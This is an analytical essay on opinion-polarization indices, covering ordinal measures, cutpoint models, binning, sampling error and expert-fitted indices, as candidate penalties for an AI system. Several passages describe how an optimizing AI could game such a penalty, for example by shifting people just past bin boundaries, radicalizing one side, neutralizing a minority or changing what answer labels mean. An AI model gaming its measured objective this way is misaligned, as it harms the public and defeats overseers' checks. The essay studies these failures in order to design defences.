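A criterion that gives only "more", "less" or "not comparable" can't set the size of a penalty. It could determine when a penalty applies, but an AI system could then avoid the penalty by making the distributions incomparable. In the "start" distribution, 60 percent of people are at "disagree" or below. If the system moved 11 percent of the population from "disagree" to neutral, the median would become neutral, and the criterion would no longer apply to anything else the system did.

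### Ordinal indices

Several economists have turned the same idea into indices. One that Silber and Yalonetzky attribute to Apouey, and that is also part of a family by Abul Naga and Yalcin (2007), in *Inequality Measurement for Ordered Response Health Data*, measures how far each cumulative share is from one half:

$$I=1-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left|P_k-\tfrac12\right|$$

In "split", every cumulative share before the last is one half, so the index is 1. In any consensus, each of these shares is either 0 or 1, so the index is 0. In "start", the shares differ from one half by 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives an index of 0.45.

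That is also the value of Lee and Sobel's $I_1$ for "start", and the two formulas are identical whenever $I_1$ uses the median and equal steps. The ordinal index contains no distances, but it gives each of the four cumulative shares the same weight, which has the same effect as making the steps equally long. The value of an "ordinal" index therefore still depends on the spacing assumption, even though the designer no longer has to state it.

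Other ordinal indices weight the cumulative shares differently. Berry and Mielke's index of ordinal variation is the average gap between two people's answers, divided by the largest possible average gap, and equals 0.65 for "start". Abul Naga and Yalcin's family of indices has two exponents, which control how sensitive the index is to people below and above the median.

If the exponents differ, the index can treat the two sides of a debate very unequally. With an exponent of 1 below the median and 4 above it, a public with 70 percent neutral people and 30 percent strong opponents scores 0.21. Replacing the opponents with strong supporters raises the score to 0.53. An AI system under such a penalty would have an incentive to radicalize opponents instead of supporters. *Consistent and inconsistent inequality indices for ordinal variables* (Yalonetzky, 2022) proposes a test for this problem.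 If an index rates one distribution as less unequal than another, it must still do so when the order of the answers is reversed in both. Some popular indices fail this test. An index for opinions should pass it, since it is arbitrary whether a questionnaire starts with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

*Ordinal and Cardinal Measures of Health Inequality* found that, in real data, rankings by health inequality depended considerably on whether the index was ordinal or used numbers assigned to the answers. Changing the weight on different parts of the distribution mattered relatively little. If the same holds for opinion surveys, a designer should spend more time on the spacing between answers than on an index's finer parameters.

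### Estimating the spacing from a model

A statistical model can estimate the spacing between answers, but it requires assumptions about the opinions behind them. *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization* (Mouw and Sobel, 2001) used such a model to re-examine the exception in DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson's study, the finding that Americans became more polarized over abortion between 1972 and 1994. The data came from a national survey question with four answers, from never permitting abortion to always permitting it, and the original study numbered them 1 to 4.

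Mouw and Sobel assumed that each person has an underlying attitude on a continuous scale and that these attitudes follow a normal bell curve in each year. Three cutpoints, $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$, divide the scale into the four answers. In year $t$, the share of people at or below answer $k$ is

$$P_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $\mu_t$ is the average attitude and $\sigma_t$ is its standard deviation. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed $\tau_1$ at −1 and $\tau_2$ at 0 and estimated the rest. If $\sigma_t$ rises over time, the public has become more polarized in their sense.

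A model with constant variance fitted the data well for 1972 to 1980, but no model with constant cutpoints came close to fitting for 1980 to 1994. Accepting such a model anyway would imply that the variance grew by about 2.3 percent a year, which would confirm the original finding.

But Mouw and Sobel had reason to think one cutpoint had moved. The third answer permitted abortion when the need for it was "clearly established", without specifying who would establish it. In 1989, the Supreme Court's *Webster* decision gave states more power to restrict abortion, and activists began asking whether women or politicians should decide. People who had understood the third answer as leaving the decision to a woman and her doctor might now associate it with state control and choose "always" instead.

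When they let the third cutpoint change after 1989, it fell from 0.495 to 0.364, the model fitted well, and the upward trend in variance disappeared. Under their preferred version, using the old cutpoint for 1990 would move 4.6 percent of respondents back from the fourth answer to the third. A change in 1988 fitted almost as well, but a change at any other date fitted clearly worse.

The result is persuasive because the researchers could explain both the date and the direction of the change. But the conclusion about polarization depended on a single movable cutpoint (the boundary between two answers), and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions can't be tested. If every cutpoint can move freely each year, the model will fit any set of answers exactly, so any change in public opinion can be attributed to a change in how people use the scale. An AI company that wanted to avoid a penalty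 could argue that its chatbot had only changed how people understood the question.

The example distributions show how much the estimated change in spread depends on the cutpoints. Under a normal curve, the answer "disagree" covers 1.09 standard deviations in "start" and 0.59 in "even". If the boundaries of "disagree" haven't moved, the standard deviation has grown by 86 percent. "Agree" covers 0.44 standard deviations in "start" and 0.59 in "even", so if its boundaries haven't moved, the standard deviation has shrunk by a quarter. Both can't be true, so either at least one boundary has moved or attitudes don't follow a normal curve.

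The normal curve is also a strange choice for detecting two camps, since it always has a single peak. The model can show that attitudes have spread out, but it can't represent a public clustered around two positions. Mouw and Sobel planned to extend it to other curves. Later work has relaxed the assumptions about cutpoints. For example, Hare's *Constrained Citizens* (2021) models American opinion from 1980 to 2016 and lets the relation between people's attitudes on issues and their underlying ideology change over time.

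If the estimated spacing is credible, a designer can use it in any index that needs distances, as Lee and Sobel suggest for their own index. Uncertainty in the model's cutpoint estimates then makes the penalty uncertain too.

### The same people with a different questionnaire

The abortion data also include a wording experiment. The survey introduced a new version of the question in 1980, and 1,320 people answered both versions that year. Only the new version referred to the law, asking what it should permit.

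| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer (never) | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Second answer | 44.2% | 32.1% |
| Third answer | 18.2% | 18.7% |
| Highest answer (always) | 27.7% | 37.2% |
| Variance, numbered 1 to 4 | 0.98 | 1.14 |

The new wording raised the variance by 16 percent among the same people. Of the 1,320, 38 percent answered the second version differently, although part of that is probably because people often answer surveys inconsistently. DiMaggio and colleagues had joined the two versions into a single series, using the average of both for 1980. After Mouw and Sobel adjusted the earlier years for the change in wording, the upward trend in variance was smaller but still statistically significant, while the trend in kurtosis was not significant.

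A penalty that compares a survey from before deployment with a reworded one from afterwards could therefore count a change in the questionnaire as an effect of the AI system. The new wording could also hide a real effect.

The number of answer options can change the result even when the question stays the same. *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* (Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima, 2021) cites the criticism that questions with only two options lead researchers to overestimate polarization, because respondents have to take a side. In the "agreement" example, everyone is neutral. If the questionnaire drops the neutral answer and people choose at random between "agree" and "disagree", the result is (0, 50, 0, 50, 0). Entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, variance rises from 0 to 1, and Sarle's coefficient reaches its maximum of 1. If the only options were "yes" and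 "no", the same neutral respondents would be indistinguishable from those in "split".

Small changes to a scale's numbering can also affect the result. A scale from 0 to 10 has a midpoint at 5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, which nobody can choose. Starnini and colleagues note that many people treat 5 as the midpoint anyway, as comparisons of the two types of left–right scale clearly show. Suppose a neutral public answers 5 on both. After rescaling, its position is 50 percent of the way along the first scale but only 44 percent along the second. Switching between them would produce a Wasserstein distance of 0.22 steps on the five-point scale, nearly half the distance from "start" to "even", without any change of opinion. Starnini and colleagues also warn that giving one side of a debate the low numbers can itself introduce bias.

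If the questionnaire has to change, researchers can at least measure the effect of the change by asking the same people both versions, as the 1980 survey did. Randomly assigning each version to half the sample is cheaper. Both methods give a correction for the population as a whole, but it may not hold in later years if the public's understanding of the words changes again.

### Splitting and merging bins

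Digital surveys often use a slider from 0 to 100, which leaves the number of bins to the designer. The simplest case to analyse is one in which each bin splits into $m$ equal parts and the people in it spread evenly over them. Entropy then becomes

$$-\sum_i m\cdot\frac{p_i}{m}\ln\frac{p_i}{m}=H+\ln m$$

so going from 5 bins to 100 adds $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, to the entropy of every distribution. In the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two people share a bin falls to $1/m$ of its old value, so the index approaches 1.

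In the Esteban–Ray index, finer bins split each group into $m$ equal parts. Summed over these parts, the group's factor $p_i^{1+\alpha}$ becomes $m\,(p_i/m)^{1+\alpha}=m^{-\alpha}p_i^{1+\alpha}$, while the distances to other groups stay the same on average. The index therefore shrinks by a factor of about $m^{\alpha}$ and approaches zero as the bins get finer. The table gives results for "start" and for its distance to "even", with all positions still measured in steps of the original scale.

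| Measure | 5 bins | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.47 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| Gini–Simpson | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Esteban–Ray, $\alpha=1$ | 0.290 | 0.155 | 0.016 |
| Variance | 1.45 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| KL divergence of "even" from "start" | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance to "even" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a designer tuned the weight of an Esteban–Ray penalty on a five-point scale and then switched to a slider with 100 bins, the penalty would be about 18 times too weak. Entropy is easier to handle because the added $\ln m$ cancels when the baseline's entropy is subtracted. However, real respondents tend to favour round numbers on a slider, which makes an even spread within each bin a poor assumption.

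Dividing each share by the width of its bin fixes the Esteban–Ray index on a fine scale. The result is a density, and as the bins shrink, the index approaches the continuous version by Duclos, Esteban and Ray instead of zero. That version needs no bins, but the designer has to choose a bandwidth $h$, which sets how far each respondent counts towards the density at nearby positions. For distributions close to a bell curve, Duclos and colleagues recommend approximately

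$$h=4.7\,n^{-0.5}\,\sigma\,\alpha^{0.1}$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

This rule was designed for incomes, and it fails badly on five-point answers. With 1,000 people distributed like "start" and $\alpha=1$, the bandwidth is 0.18 of a step. That is too narrow to connect neighbouring answers, so the estimated density has five separate spikes whose heights are inversely proportional to the bandwidth. If the survey grew to 4,000 people, the bandwidth would halve, which would double both the height of the spikes and the measured polarization. A designer who wants to use the continuous index on a coarse scale should choose a fixed bandwidth of at least about one step and keep it for every survey.

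KL divergence can only fall when bins merge. For two bins with current shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and baseline shares $b_1$ and $b_2$,

$$(p_1+p_2)\ln\frac{p_1+p_2}{b_1+b_2}\;\le\;p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{b_1}+p_2\ln\frac{p_2}{b_2}$$

The two sides are equal only if both shares have changed by the same factor. Otherwise, merging hides the movement between the two bins. Newspapers do this whenever they report a five-point question as "oppose", "neutral" and "support", with these results for the examples:

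| Distribution | Three shares | KL from "start", five answers | KL from "start", three answers | Entropy, three answers | Gini–Simpson, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (60, 20, 20) | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.56 |
| mirror | (20, 20, 60) | 0.485 | 0.439 | 0.950 | 0.56 |
| rearranged | (50, 10, 40) | 0.347 | 0.117 | 0.943 | 0.58 |
| even | (40, 20, 40) | 0.139 | 0.115 | 1.055 | 0.64 |
| split | (50, 0, 50) | 1.263 | 0.367 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
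| agreement | (0, 100, 0) | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence of "rearranged" falls by two thirds, because much of the movement was between mild and strong answers on the same side. "Split" was further from "start" than "mirror" was, but is now closer. On five answers, "start" and "rearranged" were equally diverse by both indices. Now "start" is more diverse by entropy, and "rearranged" is more diverse by the Gini–Simpson index. A designer who penalizes falls in diversity would therefore penalize the change from "start" to "rearranged" under entropy but not under Gini–Simpson.

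The Wasserstein distance and variance are much less sensitive to binning. Replacing each position with the middle of its bin moves each person by at most half a bin width. Since this happens in both distributions, the Wasserstein distance between them changes by at most one bin width, whatever their shapes.

Binning typically changes the variance by about $w^2/12$, where $w$ is the bin width, because that is the variance of people spread evenly across one bin. On the five-point scale this is 0.08, or about 6 percent of the variance of "start". Whether the variance rises or falls depends on how people are distributed inside the bins. If they are evenly spread, using midpoints makes the variance too low. If opinions follow a smooth curve with one peak, more people are on the side of each bin nearer the peak, so midpoints exaggerate their distance from the average and make the variance too high.

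### Too few people per bin

Finer bins avoid much of this loss of detail but need more respondents. Sampling errors make opinions look more uneven than they are, because some bins get a few people too many and others too few. If the estimated share in bin $i$ is $p_i+\delta_i$, then the average error in entropy is approximately

$$-\sum_i\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]}{2p_i}=-\sum_i\frac{1-p_i}{2n}=-\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

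for $K$ bins and $n$ respondents. With 1,000 respondents, the estimate is too low by only 0.002 for 5 bins, but by 0.05 for 100.

The error in estimated entropy depends on the sample size, so it does not cancel in a comparison with a baseline survey of a different size. If the baseline survey had 1,000 respondents and the next one had 10,000, measured entropy on 100 bins would rise by about 0.045 even if nobody had changed their mind. A system rewarded for diversity would then be rewarded for the larger sample. Adding $(K-1)/(2n)$ to each estimate removes most of the error as long as nearly all bins have several respondents. The Gini–Simpson estimate is too low by a factor of $1-1/n$, regardless of the number of bins, and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ corrects it exactly.

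KL divergence has a larger error of the opposite sign. If two surveys each sample $n$ people from an unchanged public and sort the answers into $K$ bins, the expected divergence between them is about $(K-1)/n$. With 1,000 people in each survey, that is 0.004 for 5 bins and 0.1 for 100 bins. The 100-bin figure is about 70% of the 0.139 divergence between "even" and "start".

Finer bins are also more likely to be empty, which can make the divergence infinite. A bin that holds 0.1 percent of the public has a 37 percent chance of having no respondents in a survey of 1,000, and with ten such bins, at least one will almost certainly be empty. Adding an imaginary respondent to each bin works reasonably well for 5 bins. For 100 bins, it adds 100 people spread evenly across the scale, about 9 percent of the enlarged sample. This makes every public look somewhat more evenly spread and hides part of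 any real change.

On a single question, using finer bins hardly affects the sampling error of the Wasserstein distance, because neighbouring bins are only a short distance apart. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of respondents, so four times as many respondents halve it. This advantage disappears when the designer compares opinions on many questions at once. With $d$ questions, where $d$ is more than two, the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. With ten questions, halving it could take $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as many respondents, because almost nobody's combination of answers is similar to anybody else's.

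Comparisons that need no distances are also subject to sampling error. Abul Naga and colleagues developed tests for whether an apparent median-preserving spread in a survey reflects one in the population. The tests mostly kept the false-alarm rate at its intended level, in some cases with as few as ten respondents. When one sample was at least ten times as large as the other, resampling the data was more reliable than using the standard formulas. But all the tests had trouble detecting a spread when the cumulative shares at the median were close to one half. This weakness is important in politics, because such shares mean that the public is split almost evenly across a boundary, and even a small influence could then decide a vote.

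### Exploiting a boundary

An optimizer with access to the bin boundaries can lower its penalty without reducing polarization much. Suppose the designers collect answers on a slider and count everything above 80 as "strongly agree". In "start", 10 percent of people are in that bin. If they are all at 81, moving them to 79 reclassifies them as mild supporters. The variance of the binned distribution then falls from 1.45 to 1.04, a drop of 28 percent, even though no one's answer moved by more than two points.

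This problem also arises in measuring poverty. Silber and Yalonetzky explain that if a government is judged by the number of people below a poverty line, it may concentrate on those just below the line and neglect the poorest. Similarly, an AI system would shift the opinions of people just past the boundary and leave the most extreme alone.

Their chapter describes a family of poverty measures that counters part of this by giving worse categories more weight. For opinions, one could give each strong answer a weight of 1 and each mild answer a weight below 0.5, and penalize the total. Moving someone from a strong answer to a mild one would then lower the penalty more than moving someone from a mild answer to neutral. However, choosing these weights also imposes an artificial spacing between the answers, and the weights don't account for differences within a bin.

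Binning can also hide harm. If each bin on the slider is 20 points wide, the system can move every neutral person from 41 to 59 without changing any index computed from the bins. If the five answers are merged into "oppose", "neutral" and "support", the system could turn all the mild opponents and supporters in "start" into strong ones. The three shares would still be (60, 20, 20), so every index computed from them would stay the same, but the variance of the original five answers would rise from 1.45 to 2.56.

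The system can also change survey results without changing anyone's opinion, by changing what the answers mean to people. If a chatbot kept describing people who "strongly" oppose a policy as violent fanatics, many of them might choose "disagree" instead of "strongly disagree" in the next survey, even though they opposed the policy as much as before. The apparent effect of *Webster* on the abortion question suggests that public debate can shift the boundary between answers in this way, even when nobody intends it.

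Random boundaries are a good defence against the first two tricks. The designers collect answers on a slider and choose the starting point of the bins at random after each survey, so the system can't target a boundary in advance. With bins 20 points wide, a person who moves from 81 to 79 has a 10 percent chance of crossing a boundary, while one who moves from 41 to 59 has a 90 percent chance. On average, the change in a person's bin is proportional to how far they have moved. A Wasserstein distance computed directly from the slider answers has the same effect with less noise.

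To guard against arbitrary spacing, a designer can compute the penalty under several plausible numberings and use the highest result. The system then gains nothing from a change that looks good under only one of them. The set of numberings should treat both ends of the scale alike. If it includes 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, it should also include the reverse, with the long step between "strongly disagree" and "disagree". A penalty on increases in variance would then be at least 0.63 for turning "start" into "mirror", compared with zero under equal spacing.

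None of this detects a change in what the answer labels mean to people. To detect one, the designers also need to ask questions that depend less on the labels, such as whether people would sign a petition or how they would vote. If the share of people who "strongly" oppose a policy falls by half but just as many would sign a petition against it, the meaning of "strongly" has probably changed more than people's opinions have.

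## Do the indices agree with one another and with experts?

On a five-point scale, some indices rank publics in nearly the same order, but others disagree on a third or more of all comparisons, so the choice of index matters. When polarization researchers rated example distributions, their ratings came closest to indices that emphasize large opposing groups, but they rated only 15 distributions. An index fitted to their ratings would also make a poor penalty, because an AI system could bring it to zero by eliminating the smaller side of a debate.

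### Sixty researchers and fifteen histograms

Koudenburg and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for experts on polarization. They found 1,157 articles on the subject from January 2015 to May 2019, kept the 391 by authors with at least two such papers, and invited 294 people. Sixty took part, 47 of them political scientists.

Each expert saw 15 histograms, each showing how 100 people answered on the five-point scale, and scored them from 0 (not at all polarized) to 100 (completely polarized). The researchers first explained that by polarization they meant the degree of dividedness, and they gave three scored examples. Unanimous strong disagreement and unanimous neutrality scored 0, and an even split between the two ends scored 100. The last two examples are "agreement" and "split", so the experts did not decide how those compare, and their ratings are informative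 only about the shapes in between.

The researchers dropped two people, one who had scored every histogram between 0 and 4 and one whose scores ran opposite to almost everyone else's. The other 58 didn't split into distinct groups, but they explained their scores in different ways. Among the 44 whose written answers the researchers could code, 77 percent mentioned clusters of opinion, 43 percent extreme positions, 39 percent distance and only 16 percent groups of similar size. One of the 44 thought the distance between groups hardly mattered, much as Musco and colleagues do.

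### An index fitted to the ratings

To turn the ratings into an index, the researchers sorted all pairs of people in each histogram by how many steps apart they were and whether they were on opposite sides of neutral. A regression then found the weights that best reproduced the average ratings:

$$P=1.07\,f_2+1.35\,f_3+1.98\,f_4$$

Here $f_2$ is the percentage of pairs in which one person mildly disagrees and the other mildly agrees, and $f_3$ and $f_4$ are the percentages of pairs three and four steps apart. In "split", 50.5 percent of the pairs are four steps apart, so the researchers fixed the weight on $f_4$ at 1.98 to give that distribution a score of exactly 100. They estimated the other two weights by regression.

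All other pairs have zero weight, even a strong opponent and a neutral person. The researchers first assumed this, then tested it by using the regression to estimate weights for pairs on the same side. The estimates were zero, but the researchers had ruled out negative weights, so the experts may have treated such pairs as a sign of less polarization.

Two of the histograms show the effect of the neutral point. In (40, 11, 28, 19, 2), one of the two largest groups strongly disagrees and the other is neutral. In (7, 38, 8, 37, 10), the two largest groups hold moderate views on opposite sides of neutral. The first histogram has a slightly higher variance (1.52 against 1.43) but a lower expert index (29 against 51).

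### Van der Eijk's and Tastle and Wierman's indices

Koudenburg and colleagues compared their index with one that Cees van der Eijk published in 2001 for ordered answers. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) explains how that index divides a distribution into layers. The "Start" distribution has three layers. The bottom layer has 10 percent of the population at every answer, the next has another 10 percent at each of the three lowest answers, and the top layer has the remaining 20 percent at "disagree".

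Each layer gets an agreement score, which is $1-(S-1)/(n-1)$ if the occupied answers are next to each other, where $S$ is the number of occupied answers and $n$ is the number of answers on the scale. Gaps between occupied answers lower the score, down to −1 when only the two ends are occupied. The layers of "start" score 0, 0.5 and 1. Weighting these scores by the layers' shares of the population (50, 30 and 20 percent) gives an agreement $A$ of 0.35. Polarization is $(1-A)/2$, or about 0.33.

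Tastle and Wierman's index, from 2007, adapts entropy to ordered answers. With $\mu$ as the average answer, it is

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2\!\left(1-\frac{|i-\mu|}{n-1}\right)$$

The logarithm now applies to the distance from the average instead of to the share. The documentation for the statistics software Stan gives 0.5 for a uniform distribution, but the value is 0.57 when there are five possible answers.

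The table puts all the indices on a scale from 0 to 100, and adds two distributions from the discussion of variance.

| Distribution | Expert index | Van der Eijk | Tastle–Wierman | Variance | Esteban–Ray, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, mirror | 33 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 33 |
| even | 46 | 50 | 57 | 50 | 38 |
| rearranged | 64 | 44 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| (0, 50, 0, 50, 0) | 54 | 42 | 42 | 25 | 50 |
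| (25, 0, 50, 0, 25) | 25 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| split | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Van der Eijk's index ranks "even" above "rearranged". The top layer of "rearranged" consists of the 20 percent of strong opponents left over after the other layers, and the index counts them as in perfect agreement. Only the expert index ranks the two moderate camps above the public with a large neutral centre, and it does so by a wide margin. Therefore, only a penalty on increases in the expert index would discourage a system from dividing that centre into two camps.

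### How well each index matches the experts

Koudenburg and colleagues measured how far each index was from the average ratings, using the root-mean-square error, roughly the size of a typical error in points. Aranda and colleagues later used the same ratings to check how each index ranks the 15 histograms. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau_B$, is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

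| Index | Typical error | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert index | 7.6 | not reported |
| Van der Eijk | 11.4 | 0.67 |
| Esteban–Ray, $\alpha=1$ | 14.3 | not reported |
| Esteban–Ray, $\alpha=0.8$ | 14.8 | 0.89 |
| Esteban–Ray, $\alpha=1.6$ | 25.9 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation | 27.9 | not reported |
| Minimal Effort to Consensus, $a=2$, $b=1.15$ | not reported | 0.89 |
| Minimal Effort to Consensus, $a=b=1$ | not reported | 0.77 |

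Van der Eijk's index has a smaller error than Esteban–Ray at $\alpha=0.8$, but its ranking is much further from the experts'. Part of the reason is that Koudenburg and colleagues took the Esteban–Ray scores directly from a software package without rescaling them. The highest possible score happens to be 100 at $\alpha=1$, but it is 66 at $\alpha=1.6$ and 200 at $\alpha=0$. The error at $\alpha=0$ was 96 points, which is therefore a poor measure of how well the index describes polarization.

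The standard deviation has a similar problem. As a percentage of its maximum, it is far above the expert index for "start", "even" and "rearranged", but the variance, its square, is within 4 points of the expert index in all three cases. No change of units would remove the gap for two moderate camps.

Aranda and colleagues prefer ranks because any increasing transformation of an index ranks publics the same way as the index itself. That is a good reason to use ranks when describing publics, but a penalty also depends on the size of the differences. If 1 percent of a unanimous public moves one step, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 5 percent of its maximum, while the variance rises to only 0.25 percent. Both indices always rank publics the same way, but a system penalized on the standard deviation would work much harder to win over the last dissenters.

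The ratings also provide little evidence for choosing parameters. Aranda and colleagues searched for the best exponents on the same 15 histograms they used for the comparison. They found several equally good pairs of exponents and chose the simplest, so 0.89 is a best case rather than a prediction for new distributions. Fifteen histograms form 105 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.89 means that about 99 of these pairs are in the experts' order, about six more than the 93 or so for the plain version at 0.77.

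To test for this, Koudenburg and colleagues left out each histogram in turn, refitted the weights on the other 14 and predicted the missing rating. The error rose from 7.6 to 9.6, still lower than for the other indices. But when they left out the histogram (7, 38, 8, 37, 10), the weight on mildly opposed pairs fell from 1.07 to 0.63. With the lower weight, two moderate camps of equal size would score about 32 instead of 54, so the index's most distinctive result depends heavily on how the experts rated one histogram.

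A drawing error in another histogram cut off the bar for one answer at 44 people, when it should have shown 80. The researchers analysed the histogram as the experts had seen it, and removing it hardly changed the weights.

### Rankings of 2.3 million distributions

Aranda and colleagues also compared the indices without experts. There are 4,598,126 ways to distribute 100 people over five answers. All the indices they tested give a distribution and its mirror image the same score, so they kept one of each pair, which left 2,299,726.

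Tastle and Wierman's index agrees most closely with variance, with a rank correlation of 0.916, as expected since both measure distance from the average answer. Esteban–Ray at $\alpha=1.6$ has a correlation below 0.4 with most of the other indices, so it reverses at least 30 percent of their comparisons. The expert index's correlations with the others are mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, and the highest is 0.697, with Tastle and Wierman's index. An index can therefore do well on the experts' 15 histograms and still differ from the expert index on many other histograms.

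These correlations give every possible distribution the same weight, however unlikely it is in a real country. The comparison also omits Sarle's coefficient and the diversity indices. Including entropy would have produced much more disagreement, because entropy ranks "split" below "start".

Even at 0.916, variance and Tastle and Wierman's index disagree about roughly 4 percent of pairs, or about 100 billion pairs of distributions. This matters for a penalty because an optimizer does not pick among them at random. Suppose two moderate camps, (0, 50, 0, 50, 0), become (15, 0, 70, 0, 15). The variance rises from 1 to 1.2, while Tastle and Wierman's index falls from 0.42 to 0.30. A system penalized on Tastle and Wierman's index would lower its penalty by making this change, even though 30 percent of people would now hold extreme views that nobody held before.

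### Different senses of polarization

The disagreement is easier to understand if polarization is several things. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine senses of the word for a single scale. Five of them can be read off the example distributions:

| Sense | start | even | rearranged | split | agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: steps between the most extreme answers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
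| Dispersion: average distance from the mean | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Coverage: share of answers with any supporters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Regionalization: empty stretches between occupied answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Groups: number of separate peaks | 1 | none | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The other four senses describe the groups: how little they overlap, how far apart their averages are, how united each one is, and how similar they are in size. Variance measures only dispersion. Esteban–Ray combines distance with group size, and the expert index adds a border at the neutral answer. Indices that combine different senses will disagree whenever those senses move in different directions.

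It isn't clear whether more or less coverage should count as more polarized. In their earlier list, Bramson and colleagues treated more coverage as more polarization, because widely varied ideas are hard to bring together. By 2017 they treated less coverage as more polarization, because polarized factions occupy only narrow bands of opinion. "Even" is more polarized than "split" on the first view and less polarized on the second. The second view, taken alone, also makes "agreement" the most polarized of all.

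*SimPol* (2026), which simulates political beliefs in European countries, treats the different senses of polarization as complementary diagnostics. Survey data support this. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) finds a rank correlation of only −0.15 between spread, measured by standard deviation, and bimodality across the 131 countries where it compares them, so knowing how widely a country's opinions are spread barely helps predict whether they form two peaks.

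Indices of the same property can still agree well. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) studies elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Most of its agreement indices correlate with one another, as do its diversity indices and its polarization indices, but correlations between the three families are mostly negative or absent. Choosing which property a penalty should protect therefore matters more than choosing among similar formulas.

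### Looking polarized and doing harm

Koudenburg and colleagues wanted an index that could predict when and over what issues conflict might arise, but they tested whether it predicted experts' ratings, not conflict itself. The experts judged static pictures of opinion distributions. Nobody asked them whether a change from one distribution to another was harmful, or what they would think of a system that had caused it.

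The expert index's one real strength as a penalty is that it never falls when people move further from neutral on their own side. For example, if a fifth of each of two moderate camps becomes extreme, the expert index rises from 54 to 60, while Esteban–Ray at $\alpha=1$ falls.

Its weakness is more serious. Aranda and colleagues point out that it is zero whenever one side of the scale is empty, however much the people on the other side differ. In "start", making the 20 percent of supporters neutral would lower the index from 33 to 0 and take an average of 0.3 steps per person, compared with 0.9 for the easiest full consensus. Making even 1 percent of the population neutral lowers the index by 1.4 points if they were mild supporters and by 0.5 if they were mild opponents. A system trying to lower the index would therefore make the minority neutral first. An expert looking at the resulting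 histogram might well judge the public less polarized.

A better test would be whether the indices predict harm, but there is little evidence on this. *A Polarized Discourse* (Koudenburg and Kashima, 2021) reports three studies that together surveyed 1,206 people in Australia and the Netherlands. In the first, 315 Australians guessed how ten other Australians would answer questions on subjects such as refugees and carbon emissions. The researchers applied the expert index to these guesses and asked each participant to imagine the subject coming up at a neighbourhood barbecue.

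Participants who perceived more polarization expected a slightly less harmonious conversation (a correlation of −0.12), but they were slightly less inclined to avoid the subject (−0.08) and expected slightly less anger, disgust and contempt (−0.09). Across the three studies, people who perceived more difference of opinion tended to be more willing to discuss an issue, whereas those who believed society was breaking up into opposing groups tended to avoid discussion and have negative expectations of it.

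These are correlations between perceptions and imagined behaviour, so they can't show what real polarization does to a country. But they don't support the idea that a higher score on the expert index means more harm. They also don't suggest that the experts' weights add much in practice, because the index correlated at about 0.88 with the plain standard deviation in all three studies.

Research on polarization has also moved toward aspects that a histogram of opinions cannot show. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2023), scholars first studied American polarization as a matter of ideology and policy, and later came to see it as an issue of emotion.

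A more useful test for a penalty would follow the same populations over time and check which index rises before people start avoiding, threatening or attacking one another. This would require comparable surveys from many places over many years. Until someone runs such a test, a designer could at least show experts pairs of opinion distributions, from before and after an optimizer lowered the index, and ask which population they would rather live in.

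## What the distribution of one opinion leaves out

An AI system can divide a public more deeply without changing the distribution of answers to any survey question. It can link people's opinions on separate issues, so that those who disagree about taxes also disagree about other issues. It can also sort people into parties and networks that dislike each other. No index computed from one opinion distribution detects either change, however well it matches expert ratings. If the designers infer opinions from what people post or click on, the system can lower its penalty by changing that behavior without changing anyone's mind.

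### People who trade places

People can change their answers while the shares stay the same, as with the chatbot that answered at random in the proportions of "start". If 10 percent of the public in "split" moved from each end to the other, no index would change, but a panel survey, which interviews the same people before and after, would find an average movement of 0.8 steps. A panel costs more than two separate polls because some people drop out. Researchers also have to store names alongside political opinions until the second interview. Because people answer inconsistently, the panel needs a comparison group that didn't use the system.

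### Linked issues

Suppose half the public supports a carbon tax and half supports higher immigration. If the two opinions are independent, a quarter of people hold each of the four possible combinations, and opponents on one question are often allies on the other. If the opinions match perfectly, there are only two camps, and they disagree about both questions, even though each question is still split 50–50.

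Joint entropy is the entropy of the combinations. Mutual information is how much one answer reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$$

| Measure | Independent | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each question | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Joint entropy | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 |
| Average number of disagreements between two random people | 1 | 1 |
| Esteban–Ray, $\alpha=1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |

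The average number of disagreements doesn't change, because it is the sum of the averages for the two questions. The sum of the variances doesn't change either, so a designer can't detect the link by measuring spread on each question separately and combining the results.

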